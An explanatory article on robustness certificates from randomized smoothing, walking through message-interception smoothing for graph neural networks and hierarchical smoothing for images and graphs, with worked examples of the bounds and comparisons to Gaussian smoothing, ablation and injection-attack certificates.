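# Gray-box and hierarchical randomized smoothing: the robustness certificates of Yan Scholten, Stephan Günnemann and colleagues

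## What does a robustness certificate guarantee, and what did earlier ones leave out?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits, called the threat model, can change a machine-learning model's prediction for a particular input. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) derives such certificates for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a web of citations or social accounts. Its threat model has attackers who control whole nodes. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) covers images as well as graphs, and attackers who change only some parts of an input, and those only by a limited amount. Yan Scholten, Jan Schuchardt and Stephan Günnemann of the Technical University of Munich wrote both papers with Aleksandar Bojchevski, and Simon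 Geisler, also of Munich, co-wrote the first. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The certificates here concern evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. For example, a spammer might rewrite the profiles of a few accounts, or someone might alter three pixels of a photograph. Attacks that corrupt the training data have their own certificates, such as those in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

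B(x) is the set of all inputs that an attacker could make from a clean input x. A certificate for a classifier g at x guarantees that g(x̃) = g(x) for every x̃ in B(x). It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, so researchers report both the certified ratio, which is the share of test inputs whose predictions have certificates, and the certified accuracy, which is the share whose predictions are both certified and correct. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, because most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify predictions that are safe.

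### Why the authors want proofs

Most researchers working on robust graph networks take an easier approach than certification. They filter out suspicious edges, change the architecture or adjust the training, and then test the result against known attacks. Scholten and colleagues object that such a test covers only existing attacks, and that a stronger attack may later break the defence.

They cite *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), first presented at NeurIPS 2022. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, picked seven popular ones before running any experiment, and built an attack for each using full knowledge of the model and its protections. Most of the seven did little or no better than an undefended network, and some did worse. One of them, SVD-GCN, simplifies the graph before classifying it, which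 incidentally removes the kind of edge that earlier attacks inserted. An attack that chose edges likely to survive the simplification reduced its accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

The study supports the case for certificates somewhat indirectly, because its main attacks add and delete edges, whereas Scholten and his co-authors certify against changed node features. Only one of the seven defences had considered features at all. But the same reasoning applies to features. A successful attack sets an upper bound on a model's robustness, while a failed attack proves nothing, since the next one may succeed. A certificate provides a lower bound.

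### How an attack travels through a graph

In a graph neural network, each node starts with a list of features, such as the words in a paper. In every layer, each node combines its representation with those of its neighbours. This process, called message passing, lets one node's features influence the prediction for another.

In an example graph of five nodes, the target v has neighbours a and b, a is also connected to c, and c is also connected to d. Every node starts with the number 0. Each of the network's two layers replaces a node's number with the average over itself and its neighbours, and the network labels v suspicious if its final number is above 0.5. An attacker who controls c sets its number to 9. After the first layer, a holds 3, the average of a, v and c, while v and b still hold 0. After the second layer, v holds 1, the average of v, a and b, so its label flips even though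 the attacker never changed v or any of its neighbours.

If the attacker had controlled d instead, v would not have been affected. The change would have reached c after the first layer and a after the second, which is the last. The receptive field of v, meaning the nodes whose features can affect its prediction, is v, a, b and c. In a network with k layers, a node's receptive field extends k hops. Real networks use learned weights and nonlinear functions instead of a plain average, but a message still travels at most one hop per layer.

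### Randomized smoothing

It is hard to prove directly that a large neural network is robust, because an attack can interact with the weights in too many ways. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. Later work builds on the version from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Randomized smoothing takes any base classifier f and makes many randomly altered copies of the input, for example by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. It then runs f on each copy and returns the class f predicts most often. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier g, and the guarantee applies to g, not f. In practice, f also has to be trained on noisy inputs, or it will classify the copies badly.

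The label probability p is the chance that f gives the winning class on a random copy. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often it wins. A standard confidence interval then gives a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the class wins 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.90. The certificate therefore has a 0.1% risk of error, and lowering that risk requires more samples or a weaker bound.

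When an attacker changes the input, the label probability changes from p to some unknown value. Because only p is known about f, the proof uses the lowest value that any classifier with the same p on copies of the clean input could have on copies of the attacked input. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the classifier that reaches this minimum. It gives the class on the noisy copies that are most likely to come from the clean input relative to the attacked one, starting with the highest ratio and continuing until their total probability under the clean input reaches p. This is the worst case because copies of the attacked input seldom fall among them. If this classifier still gives the class more than half the time after the attack, then f does too, and the majority vote doesn't change.

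For Gaussian noise the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack, and its label probability after the attack is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here ε is the length of the change (the square root of the summed squared changes to all values), Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose p = 0.90, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and ε/σ is 0.80, so the formula gives Φ(1.28 − 0.80) = Φ(0.48) = 0.68. The class keeps at least 68% of the vote, so the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.7 the formula gives 0.45 and the certificate fails. The certificate holds when ε is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.64 here. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker could move one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, without changing the prediction.

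More noise raises the break-even point for a given p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with a classifier that correctly classified 67% of unattacked images. For radius 3, they needed four times as much noise, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and accuracy on unattacked images to 44%.

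They also proved that the bound is tight. For any change longer than the certified radius, some classifier with the same label probabilities would give a different answer. Getting a better guarantee than Gaussian noise gives from those probabilities alone therefore requires knowing more about the model or choosing a kind of randomness better matched to the attacker.

### Hiding instead of adding noise

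Gaussian noise works well against an attacker who changes many values slightly, but badly against one who changes a few values drastically. Switching eight grey-scale pixels from black to white already makes a change of length 2.8. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) therefore proposed ablation, which hides pixels instead of adding noise to them. Each random copy of the image keeps k of its d pixels and replaces the rest with a token that matches no colour.

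The proof is short and needs no worst-case classifier. Suppose the attacker has changed ρ pixels. Whenever none of them is among the k that remain visible, the clean copy and the attacked copy are identical, and f must give the same answer on both. Votes can differ only in the other cases, whose probability is

Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) counts the ways to choose k pixels out of d. The label probability therefore moves by at most Δ, and the prediction is safe if p − Δ > 0.5. The size of the change to each pixel does not enter the formula at all.

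On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi did best with k = 45. Eight attacked pixels then give Δ ≈ 0.38, so the winning class needs about 88% of the vote. They certified more than half of the test images against eight attacked pixels, with 96.7% accuracy on unattacked images. A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues, which overwrites pixels with random values, certified a median of four pixels. Levine and Feizi attribute their better result to the token because, unlike random values, it lets the base classifier tell which pixels are genuine.

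Ablation can certify only a limited number of changed pixels, though. At k = 45, Δ exceeds one half once the attacker can change twelve pixels, so there is no certificate even if the vote is unanimous. Gaussian smoothing has no such limit in principle, since its certified radius grows without bound as p approaches 1.

### The first smoothing certificate for graphs

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) extended smoothing to graph neural networks. The networks' inputs are zeros and ones (an edge exists or not, a word occurs or not), so the noise flips bits. Flipping all bits at the same rate ruins a graph, because almost all possible edges are absent. On Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers, a flip rate of only 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper, while the average paper has 6. Bojchevski and colleagues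 therefore flip ones at a high rate, p₋, and zeros at a low rate, p₊. The attacker also has separate budgets for deleting and adding bits, and can use them anywhere in the graph.

The Neyman-Pearson argument comes down to counting here. Let p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 and p = 0.90, and suppose the attacker changes one bit from 1 to 0. That bit reads 1 in 40% of the clean copies but in only 1% of the attacked copies. The worst-case classifier predicts the class on all copies where the bit reads 1, which account for 0.40 of its 0.90 before the attack and contribute 0.01 after it. The other 0.50 must come from copies where the bit reads 0. These make up 60% of clean copies and 99% of attacked ones, so they contribute 0.50 × 0.99/0.60 = 0.825 after the attack. The total is 0.835, which is above one half. If the attacker instead changes a bit from 0 to 1, the same calculation gives 0.545, and two such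 changes give 0.33.

The experiments showed the same asymmetry. With these flip rates, the largest certified budget against attacks on node attributes in Cora-ML averaged 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions per target node. The average was about 2 of either with a single flip rate, and also with Levine and Feizi's ablation applied to individual attributes. Whether ablation is better than noise therefore depends on the data and on what the attacker can do.

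This certificate is black-box, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this an advantage because they don't have to analyze message passing and the method applies to any graph network. White-box certificates use the network's architecture and weights. Earlier ones for graphs apply only to particular architectures, and each new architecture needs a new derivation. A gray-box certificate uses some knowledge of the architecture, such as the rule that messages travel one hop per layer, but not the weights.

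Scholten and colleagues criticize the 2020 certificate on two related points. First, it covers only a few changed attributes, while someone who controls an account or a paper can rewrite everything in it. A node in Cora-ML has 2,879 attributes, far more than the budget of ten deletions or three additions for the whole graph. Second, the bound depends only on the number of flipped bits, not on where they are, so in the five-node graph above, a flipped bit at d, which cannot reach v, counts as much as one at v itself. Their 2022 method addresses this by randomly intercepting messages on their way to the target.

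Another gap concerns attackers with two limits, who can change at most r entities (pixels or nodes) and by no more than ε in total. Earlier certificates cover these attackers, because an attacker with two limits can do no more than an attacker with one, but they alter the input more than necessary. Gaussian smoothing adds noise to all 1,024 pixels of a small image even if the attacker can reach only three, and ablation erases pixels completely even if the attacker could change them only slightly. In their 2023 paper, Scholten and colleagues aimed to use both limits by adding noise to a random selection of entities and leaving the rest unchanged.

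## How does intercepting messages protect against attackers who control whole nodes?

The 2022 method assumes an attacker who controls up to ρ nodes of a graph, chosen to do the most damage, and can rewrite all their features but cannot change the edges. In a citation graph, for example, the attacker could replace all the words in ρ papers but could not add or remove a citation. Altering one word of a Cora-ML paper counts as much toward ρ as altering all 2,879.

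Scholten and colleagues make each random copy of the graph in two independent steps. They delete each edge with probability p_d, and they ablate each node with probability p_a, replacing all its features with a learned token. The base classifier, which can be any message-passing network, then classifies the target node v in each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the majority vote.

Deleting an edge blocks messages along it in every layer, but ablating a node replaces only its initial features, so the node still passes on what it receives from its neighbours. In the five-node graph from the previous section, v has neighbours a and b, c is attached to a, and d is attached to c. If an attacker controls c, the false message has to travel from c to a and then to v. Deleting either edge or ablating c stops the message, but ablating a does not.

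### From intercepted messages to a certificate

Suppose we apply the same random choices to the clean graph and the attacked one. Whenever no message from an attacked node reaches v, the network classifies v from the same information in both graphs and gives the same answer. The answers can differ only when at least one such message gets through, which happens with probability Δ, so the probability of any class can change by at most Δ. Levine and Feizi's proof for images has the same form, with a hidden pixel in place of an intercepted message.

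The worst case is that all the copies within the attacker's reach used to vote for the winning class and now vote for the runner-up. The winner's probability p₁ then falls by Δ while the runner-up's probability p₂ rises by Δ. The prediction is safe if

p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ.

With only two classes, this is the same as p₁ − Δ > 0.5.

As in other smoothing methods, p₁ and p₂ must be estimated. Scholten and colleagues use 1,000 copies to find the two leading classes, then 3,000 more to compute a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. Both bounds hold simultaneously with 99% confidence. The smoothed classifier abstains if the lower bound on p₁ does not exceed the upper bound on p₂.

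This argument is quite pessimistic because it assumes that a single attacked message is enough to flip the prediction. A network that averages over twenty neighbours will often give the same answer when one of them sends false information. However, the assumption means that Δ doesn't depend on the network's weights, the number of features per node or the size of the attacker's changes. The certificate is gray-box in the sense that computing Δ takes only the graph, the number of layers and the two probabilities p_d and p_a.

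### How likely is a message to get through?

Take a single attacked node w. A path q with |q| edges stays open if all its edges survive, which has probability (1 − p_d)^|q|. At least one path must be open, and w itself must escape ablation. This gives

Δ_w ≤ [1 − ∏(1 − (1 − p_d)^|q|)] (1 − p_a).

The product runs over all paths from w to v that visit no node twice and have no more edges than the network has layers. A node outside the receptive field has no such path, so its Δ_w is zero. If the attacker controls the target v itself, the attack doesn't have to cross any edge, so Δ_v is 1 − p_a.

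With p_d = 0.3, p_a = 0.8 and two layers, the values in the five-node graph are 0.2 for v, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for each of its neighbours, 0.7² × 0.2 = 0.098 for c, and 0 for d. Extra connections raise these values. If c were also attached to b, the second path to v would raise c's value from 0.098 to 0.148.

For ρ attacked nodes, the bound is

Δ ≤ 1 − ∏(1 − Δ_i),

where the product covers the ρ nodes in the receptive field with the largest individual values. Taking the largest is necessary because the defender doesn't know which nodes the attacker controls.

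Both formulas treat the paths as independent, although paths often share edges. An exact calculation would have to consider every combination of paths, which for 30 paths means about a billion terms. Assuming independence is safe because paths that share an edge tend to fail together. Suppose three attacked nodes are all attached to a, and can reach v only through it. Each one's message fails to reach a with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. At least one message reaches v with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.86³) = 0.255, while the formula gives 0.266. The two differ because deleting the edge between a and v stops all three messages at once. Harris's inequality, a 1960 result in probability theory, covers the general case. When edges survive independently, the chance that all paths are blocked is at least as high as the product of their separate chances of being blocked. The formula can therefore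 overestimate Δ but never underestimate it, so the approximation may leave a node uncertified but cannot produce a false certificate.

The bound is exact when no two paths share an edge. This is always true for one attacked node and a network of at most two layers, since a direct edge and two-step paths through different neighbours share no edges. With ablation alone, the bound is exact for any number of attacked nodes, because Δ = 1 − p_a^ρ then does not depend on edges.

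With several attacked nodes and edge deletion, the bound is usually close. The worst-case attacker spreads the nodes over different neighbours of the target so that no single deletion stops two messages. Messages have to share an edge only when there are more attacked nodes than neighbours. Scholten and colleagues also derived an exact recursive formula for receptive fields that are trees, which is the case for a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML with two layers. They found that the gain over the simpler bound may be small in practice, because the worst-case attacker avoids shared edges where possible.

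### A worked example

Suppose the winning class has probability 0.75 and the runner-up 0.15. The gap is 0.60, so the prediction is safe as long as Δ is below 0.30. Suppose also that every attacked node is two hops from the target and has a single path to it, with p_d = 0.3 and p_a = 0.8 as before. Each node then contributes 0.098, and Δ for ρ nodes is 1 − 0.902^ρ. The last column shows the results without edge deletion, when Δ is 1 − 0.8^ρ.

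| Attacked nodes | Δ with deletion and ablation | Δ with ablation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.266 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.590 |

The certificate holds against three attacked nodes with both steps, but only one with ablation alone. This comparison assumes the same label probabilities in both cases, which is unlikely to be exactly true, since a network that sees all the edges may well predict one label more consistently. However, the gap between the classes would have to exceed 0.72 to certify two nodes with ablation alone.

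Edge deletion gives no protection if the attacker controls the target, some if the attacker controls a neighbour, and more against nodes further away. If the attacker may choose any nodes in the five-node graph, the worst pair is v and one of its neighbours, for which Δ is 1 − 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.312. The same vote is therefore not certified against an attacker who controls this pair, even though it is safe from one who controls three distant nodes.

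### A ceiling on the number of attacked nodes

The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so Δ must stay below 0.5 for any certificate to exist. This limits the number of attacked nodes however good the model is. With ablation alone, the condition 1 − p_a^ρ < 0.5 means p_a must exceed the ρ-th root of 0.5, which is 0.5 for one attacked node, 0.707 for two and 0.933 for ten. To certify ten attacked nodes, the network would have to classify copies in which fewer than one node in fifteen keeps its features.

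At p_a = 0.8, the ceiling is three nodes with ablation alone, and adding edge deletion raises it to six in the worked example. A better network or more random copies cannot raise it further. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that certificates without such a ceiling, like those from Gaussian smoothing, are theoretically tighter, and they leave stronger gray-box certificates to future work.

The 2022 method has a slightly higher ceiling than the older ablation method. Levine and Feizi keep a fixed number of pixels visible in each copy, whereas the 2022 method randomly ablates each node independently of the others. Suppose a receptive field has ten nodes, of which one is visible on average. If exactly one is visible every time, two attacked nodes can never be visible together, so each adds a full 0.1 to Δ and the ceiling is four nodes. With independent ablation, some copies show several attacked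 nodes at once, which leaves more copies that show none and raises the ceiling to six. The difference shrinks as the receptive field grows, but most receptive fields in these graphs are small.

### Certificates without sampling

For small receptive fields, Scholten and colleagues also propose a variant that computes the label probabilities exactly. It deletes whole nodes instead of ablating them. Each copy keeps the target and exactly k other nodes of its receptive field, so the number of possible copies is finite and the network can classify all of them.

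Many of these copies are equivalent. In one example, the target has nine other nodes in its receptive field and k is 3. Keeping nodes 1, 3 and 6 gives the same prediction as keeping 1, 3 and 7, because nodes 6 and 7 are cut off from the target without their neighbours. The algorithm therefore lists only the connected groups of nodes around the target, runs the network once for each group, and counts how many copies each group represents.

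The resulting certificate does not have the 1% risk of error. In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues used this variant wherever there were fewer than 100,000 possible copies, and sampled otherwise. On Cora-ML, when they kept a tenth of each receptive field, about half of the certificates could be exact, and for those the network had to classify only 28% of the possible copies. The grouping saves less in dense graphs, and in a fully connected one it is slower than going through the whole list. The algorithm also has to process each receptive field separately.

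### What if the attacker adds edges or nodes?

The bound on Δ requires a list of all paths to the target, and an attacker who can insert edges can create unlimited new paths. The 2022 certificate doesn't cover inserted edges. Deleting edges is less of a threat because it leaves fewer messages to intercept, and Scholten and colleagues say they could extend the method to cover deletions. They chose not to because the 2020 certificate by Bojchevski and colleagues already covers changed edges.

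The number of paths can also be very large even without an attack. Scholten and colleagues reply that most real graphs are sparse, that removing some edges beforehand reduces the number further, and that the paths need to be computed only once per graph.

Later work handles inserted edges by dividing up the graph. *AGNNCert* (2025) splits it into subgraphs so that inserting or deleting an edge affects only one of them, then takes a majority vote over the subgraphs. Its certified accuracy on nodes is about 70% against 200 arbitrarily changed edges, and the guarantee does not rely on sampling. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to attacks on the training data. It divides the edges among separately trained networks, so that one false edge can change only one vote. Scholten and Günnemann are co-authors,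 but the paper does not fill the gap in the 2022 certificate, because that certificate concerns attacks on a model that has already been trained.

Inserted and deleted nodes are a partial exception. Edge deletion offers some protection, because a new node cannot affect the prediction if every path from it to the target is broken. Ablation doesn't, because an ablated node still sends the token to its neighbours, and the clean graph contains no such message. Even with edge deletion, the calculation requires knowing how the inserted or deleted nodes connect to the target. A defender knows this for nodes already in the graph, which an attacker might delete or might have inserted, but not for nodes that an attacker has yet to add.

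### The 2024 certificate against injected nodes

Adding nodes is often easier than taking over existing ones, as with creating fake accounts rather than stealing real ones. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) certify predictions against an attacker who adds up to ρ nodes with any features and at most τ edges each. They build directly on the 2022 method, keeping its worst-case assumption that a single attacked message flips the prediction, its condition on the gap between the two leading classes, and its treatment of paths as independent.

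However, they delete nodes along with all their edges instead of ablating them, so a deleted node sends no messages. They took this sampling from *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* by Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023). Ten injected nodes with five edges each add 50 edges. Deleting each edge with probability 0.9 removes all 50 in only 0.5% of copies, while deleting each node with probability 0.9 removes all ten nodes in 35%. The 2024 method uses both kinds of deletion, with probability p_e for edges and p_n for nodes. A path of |q| edges then stays open with probability [(1 − p_e)(1 − p_n)]^|q|, because every edge on the path must survive, as must the node that sends the message and every node that passes it on.

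Because the new nodes' connections are unknown, Lai and colleagues search for the most damaging way to attach them within the limit of τ edges. They also certify many targets together. Certifying targets one at a time means assuming, for each target, that all the injected nodes are placed around it. But the attacker produces only one graph, and an edge used against one target is usually of little use against another.

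In one experiment on Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 papers, p_e was 0.9 and p_n was 0.8, so a message from an injected neighbour gets through in 2% of copies. Even if the vote for a target is unanimous, the certificate fails once 35 injected nodes are directly attached to it, since 1 − 0.98³⁵ is just over 0.5. An attacker with 140 nodes and four edges each has 560 edges, enough to do this to 16 targets, so by this rough count 84 out of 100 should be safe. Lai and colleagues certified 81.2%, using a calculation that also includes indirect messages and votes that are not unanimous. Their earlier certificate, which checks one target at a time, certified none.

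Finding the worst attack exactly is intractable for large budgets, so Scholten and colleagues allow fractional edges, which turns the search into a linear program that takes about a minute to solve. This can only overestimate the damage, so the certificate remains valid, but it is weaker than necessary. With 20 injected nodes in the same setting, the new method certified 97% of the targets and the old one 100%. Both use the same smoothed classifier, so a defender can compute both certificates and use the better one.

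The guarantee gives a minimum number of targets whose predictions will survive, but doesn't identify which ones. The linear program handles only two-layer networks, and the attacker cannot add edges between existing nodes. The deletion rates are also so high that a paper with four neighbours receives a message from any of them in at most 8% of copies. Most of the votes therefore depend on the paper's own features alone, which makes the classifier naturally hard to attack through neighbours' messages. Lai and colleagues did, however, exclude settings in which the smoothed classifier was less accurate than a network that ignores the graph.

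## How does hierarchical smoothing certify an input when only some of its parts are attacked?

The 2022 certificate assumes that an attacker who controls a node can rewrite it completely. Many attackers can make only limited changes. Someone who doctors a photograph may need to keep the changes small enough to escape notice, and a spammer may be able to remove only some of the words in a profile. The 2023 method by Scholten and colleagues is designed for such attackers.

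The method treats an input as a table with one row per entity. Each row holds the three colour values of a pixel in a colour image, or the features of a node in a graph. The attacker can change up to r rows, and the total change across these rows, measured by a chosen norm, must not exceed ε. For images, Scholten and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, as in Gaussian smoothing. With r = 3 and ε = 0.3, the attacker could change a single colour value by 0.3, or one value in each of three pixels by 0.17.

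When the features are zeros and ones, two budgets replace ε. The attacker can add at most r_a ones and delete at most r_d ones, across no more than r nodes. In a citation graph with r = 1, r_a = 0 and r_d = 40, the attacker can delete up to 40 words from one paper, but not 20 words from each of two papers. As in the 2022 method, the attacker cannot change the edges.

### Adding noise to a random selection

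Hierarchical smoothing makes each random copy in two steps. It first selects each entity independently with probability p, then adds noise to the selected entities and leaves the rest unchanged. The smoothed classifier takes the majority vote as before. From here on, p is this selection probability, and p_X is the label probability.

The noise can be any kind that affects each value independently and already has a certificate. Scholten and colleagues use Gaussian noise for images and the bit-flip noise of Bojchevski and colleagues for graphs.

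The selection probability is usually high. With p = 0.85, about 870 of the 1,024 pixels in a small image receive noise and 154 stay exact. If the attacker has changed three pixels, all three receive noise in 0.85³ = 61% of copies. In the other 39%, the classifier sees at least one of them exactly as the attacker left it. In general, the probability that at least one of r attacked entities escapes the noise is

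Δ = 1 − p^r.

This is the formula from the 2022 ablation-only method, except that p is now the probability of receiving noise instead of the probability of ablation.

### The extra column

Each copy also has an extra column, with a 1 for every entity that the first step selected and a 0 for every other entity. For an image, this is a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. The classifier can use the column to tell exact values from noisy ones, or ignore it.

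The column mainly simplifies the proof. The Neyman-Pearson argument compares how likely a given copy is to come from the clean input and from the attacked one. Suppose there were no column and an attacked node appeared in a copy with exactly its clean features. If the copy came from the clean graph, either the first step did not select the node, or it did and the noise flipped nothing. If it came from the attacked graph, the noise must have reversed every bit the attack changed. The ratio of these probabilities depends on the details of the attack, so a certificate for every attack within the limits would be hard to compute.

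The column removes the ambiguity. If it marks every attacked entity as selected, the copy could come from either input. Each input produces such copies with probability 1 − Δ. If the column marks at least one attacked entity as unselected, that entity has either its clean value or the attacker's value, so only one of the two inputs could have produced the copy. Each input produces copies of this second kind with probability Δ. Neither input can produce any other combination, such as an unselected pixel with a colour that it has in neither input.

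### From the label probability to a guarantee

The worst-case classifier gives the winning class on every copy that only the clean input can produce. These copies contribute Δ to that class's label probability, and the attack removes them all. The attacked input produces new copies in their place, and the classifier gives none of them the winning class.

The remaining p_X − Δ must come from copies in which every attacked entity receives noise. Within this group, the class therefore has a probability of

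(p_X − Δ) / (1 − Δ).

Unattacked entities have the same distribution whether the copy comes from the clean or the attacked input, so the comparison can ignore them. This leaves an ordinary smoothing problem for the r attacked rows, all of them noisy. An existing certificate for that noise uses the transformed probability to compute the lowest value it could have after the attack. Multiplying the result by 1 − Δ gives a lower bound on the label probability for the whole attacked input, and the prediction is safe if this bound exceeds 0.5.

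A defender only has to check the case of exactly r attacked entities, because attacking fewer makes Δ smaller and the bound higher. It doesn't matter which r entities are attacked. The extra computation is trivial, since Δ is the only new quantity.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the condition becomes

(1 − Δ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_X − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − ε/σ) > 0.5,

which is the same as

ε < σ [Φ⁻¹((p_X − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

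Suppose p = 0.85, p_X = 0.95 and three pixels are attacked (r = 3). Then Δ is 0.386 and the transformed probability is 0.564/0.614 = 0.919. The two inverse values are 1.40 and 0.89, so the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.50σ. With the same p and p_X, the limit is 1.34σ for one attacked pixel and 0.98σ for two. There is no certificate for four, because p_X − Δ falls to 0.47, which is below 0.5.

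This condition requires the winning class to keep more than half of the vote. Scholten and colleagues also derive a version for several classes, which only requires the winner to stay ahead of the runner-up. In the worst case, the runner-up gains all the copies that only the attacked input can produce, and also votes among the noisy copies. If the winner has 0.90 of the vote and the runner-up 0.04, with the same p and r, the certified length rises from 0.09σ to 0.32σ. This second version may have no closed formula for the largest ε, but a computer can find it by trying different values.

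### Binary features

With binary features, the procedure is the same except that the 2020 calculation by Bojchevski and colleagues replaces the Gaussian formula. The amount of computation this requires does not depend on the size of the input, so the method can handle nodes with thousands of features.

The earlier example used flip rates of 60% for ones and 1% for zeros, and a label probability of 0.90. If only a random 80% of nodes receive this noise and the attacker controls one node, Δ is 0.2 and the transformed probability is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.794 at worst, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a bound of 0.635, so the prediction is certified. Adding one word instead lowers the 0.875 to 0.530 at worst, and the resulting bound of 0.424 is too low for a certificate. With noise on every node, the bounds were 0.835 for deletion and 0.545 for addition, both high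 enough for a certificate.

### Why the gain has to come from the base classifier

In the Gaussian example with three attacked pixels, hierarchical smoothing certifies changes of up to 0.50σ, while plain Gaussian smoothing with the same label probability of 0.95 certifies 1.64σ. Ablation certifies the input however much the attacker changes the three pixels, because its condition is p_X − Δ > 0.5 and 0.95 − 0.386 = 0.564.

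With equal label probabilities and the same p and σ, hierarchical smoothing certifies only predictions that ablation and plain noise would both certify. A noise certificate can only lower the transformed probability, so after multiplication by 1 − Δ, the hierarchical bound is at most p_X − Δ, which is the bound for ablation. The transformed probability is also never higher than p_X, and multiplying by 1 − Δ reduces the result further, so the hierarchical bound cannot exceed the one for plain noise.

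The table gives the label probability that each method needs to certify three attacked pixels, with p = 0.85 for hierarchical smoothing and ablation.

| Length of the change | Plain Gaussian noise | Ablation | Hierarchical smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.540 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| 0.5σ | 0.691 | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| 1σ | 0.841 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| 2σ | 0.977 | 0.886 | 0.999 |

Even for a tiny change, hierarchical smoothing requires a label probability of at least 0.886, because the proof makes no assumptions about f. If an attacked pixel receives no noise, f might return a different label however small the change, so the proof treats every such copy as if its label had changed.

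Any advantage must therefore come from a higher label probability. There is good reason to expect one, because a partly noisy copy contains more information than the copies used by either older method. A classifier that reads the extra column could replace every noisy pixel with a token to recreate an ablated copy, or add noise to the exact pixels to recreate a fully noisy one. So the best possible classifier for hierarchical copies is at least as accurate as the best one for ablation with the same p, or for Gaussian noise with the same σ, though a trained network may fall short of this.

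However, the hierarchical certificate also requires more votes for the predicted label, so higher accuracy at the same settings is not enough. At a label probability of 0.95, certifying three pixels against a total change of 0.35 requires σ = 0.21 with plain Gaussian smoothing and σ = 0.70 with hierarchical smoothing at p = 0.85. Hierarchical smoothing would leave 154 pixels exact, but the noise on the other 870 would be more than three times as strong. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two images is easier to classify.

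### Noise and ablation as special cases

When p = 1, every entity receives noise. Δ is then zero, so r drops out of the formula and the certificate is the ordinary one for that noise. When p = 0, no entity receives noise, so Δ is 1 and the method certifies nothing.

If the second step replaces each selected entity with a fixed token instead of adding noise, the transformed probability does not fall further under attack, and the final bound is p_X − Δ, as in ablation. Very strong Gaussian noise has almost the same effect, because ε/σ approaches zero as σ grows. Hierarchical smoothing therefore has a range of settings between the two older methods. A defender can raise p to protect against more attacked entities, or raise σ to protect against larger changes to each one.

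Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier certificate for point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space) divided the random copies in a similar way, but it used only ablation. Their new step is to pass the probability left after subtracting Δ to a second certificate. A new kind of noise therefore doesn't need a new proof, as long as it acts on each value independently and has its own certificate.

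### Combining the two methods

For graphs, a defender who deletes edges at random as well as adding noise can replace 1 − p^r with the smaller Δ that Scholten and colleagues derived in 2022. A copy then counts as lost only if an attacked node receives no noise and its message reaches the target.

The 2022 example had three attacked nodes two hops from the target, each with a single path to it, and an edge deletion probability of 0.3. Suppose the features are continuous and each node now receives Gaussian noise with probability 0.8 instead of being ablated. Without edge deletion, Δ is 0.488, and even a label probability of 0.95 is too low for a certificate. With edge deletion, Δ is 0.266, and at the same label probability the certificate covers changes of up to 1.02σ. In practice, the label probability would probably be lower with edge deletion, because it makes classification harder. Scholten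 and colleagues suggest combining edge deletion with hierarchical smoothing in an appendix but do not test it.

They also suggest giving entities different selection probabilities. The defender must then assume that the attacker picks the r entities with the lowest probabilities, so raising the probability for a few nodes doesn't strengthen the guarantee if the attacker can choose others. It can help if the defender knows that the attacker will target one cluster of nodes before another.

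Another proposal, which Scholten and colleagues also did not implement, could cover attacks on edges, including the inserted edges that the 2022 certificate cannot handle. It applies the same two steps to the table of edges, selecting some nodes at random and then flipping entries only in their rows. The guarantee would cover an attacker who can change the outgoing edges of at most r nodes.

### Limits of the method

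Like ablation, hierarchical smoothing can certify robustness against only a limited number of attacked entities, because Δ must stay below 0.5. At p = 0.85 the limit is four entities, and certifying four requires a label probability above 0.978. Covering more requires a higher p, which leaves fewer entities unchanged and brings the method closer to adding noise to every entity.

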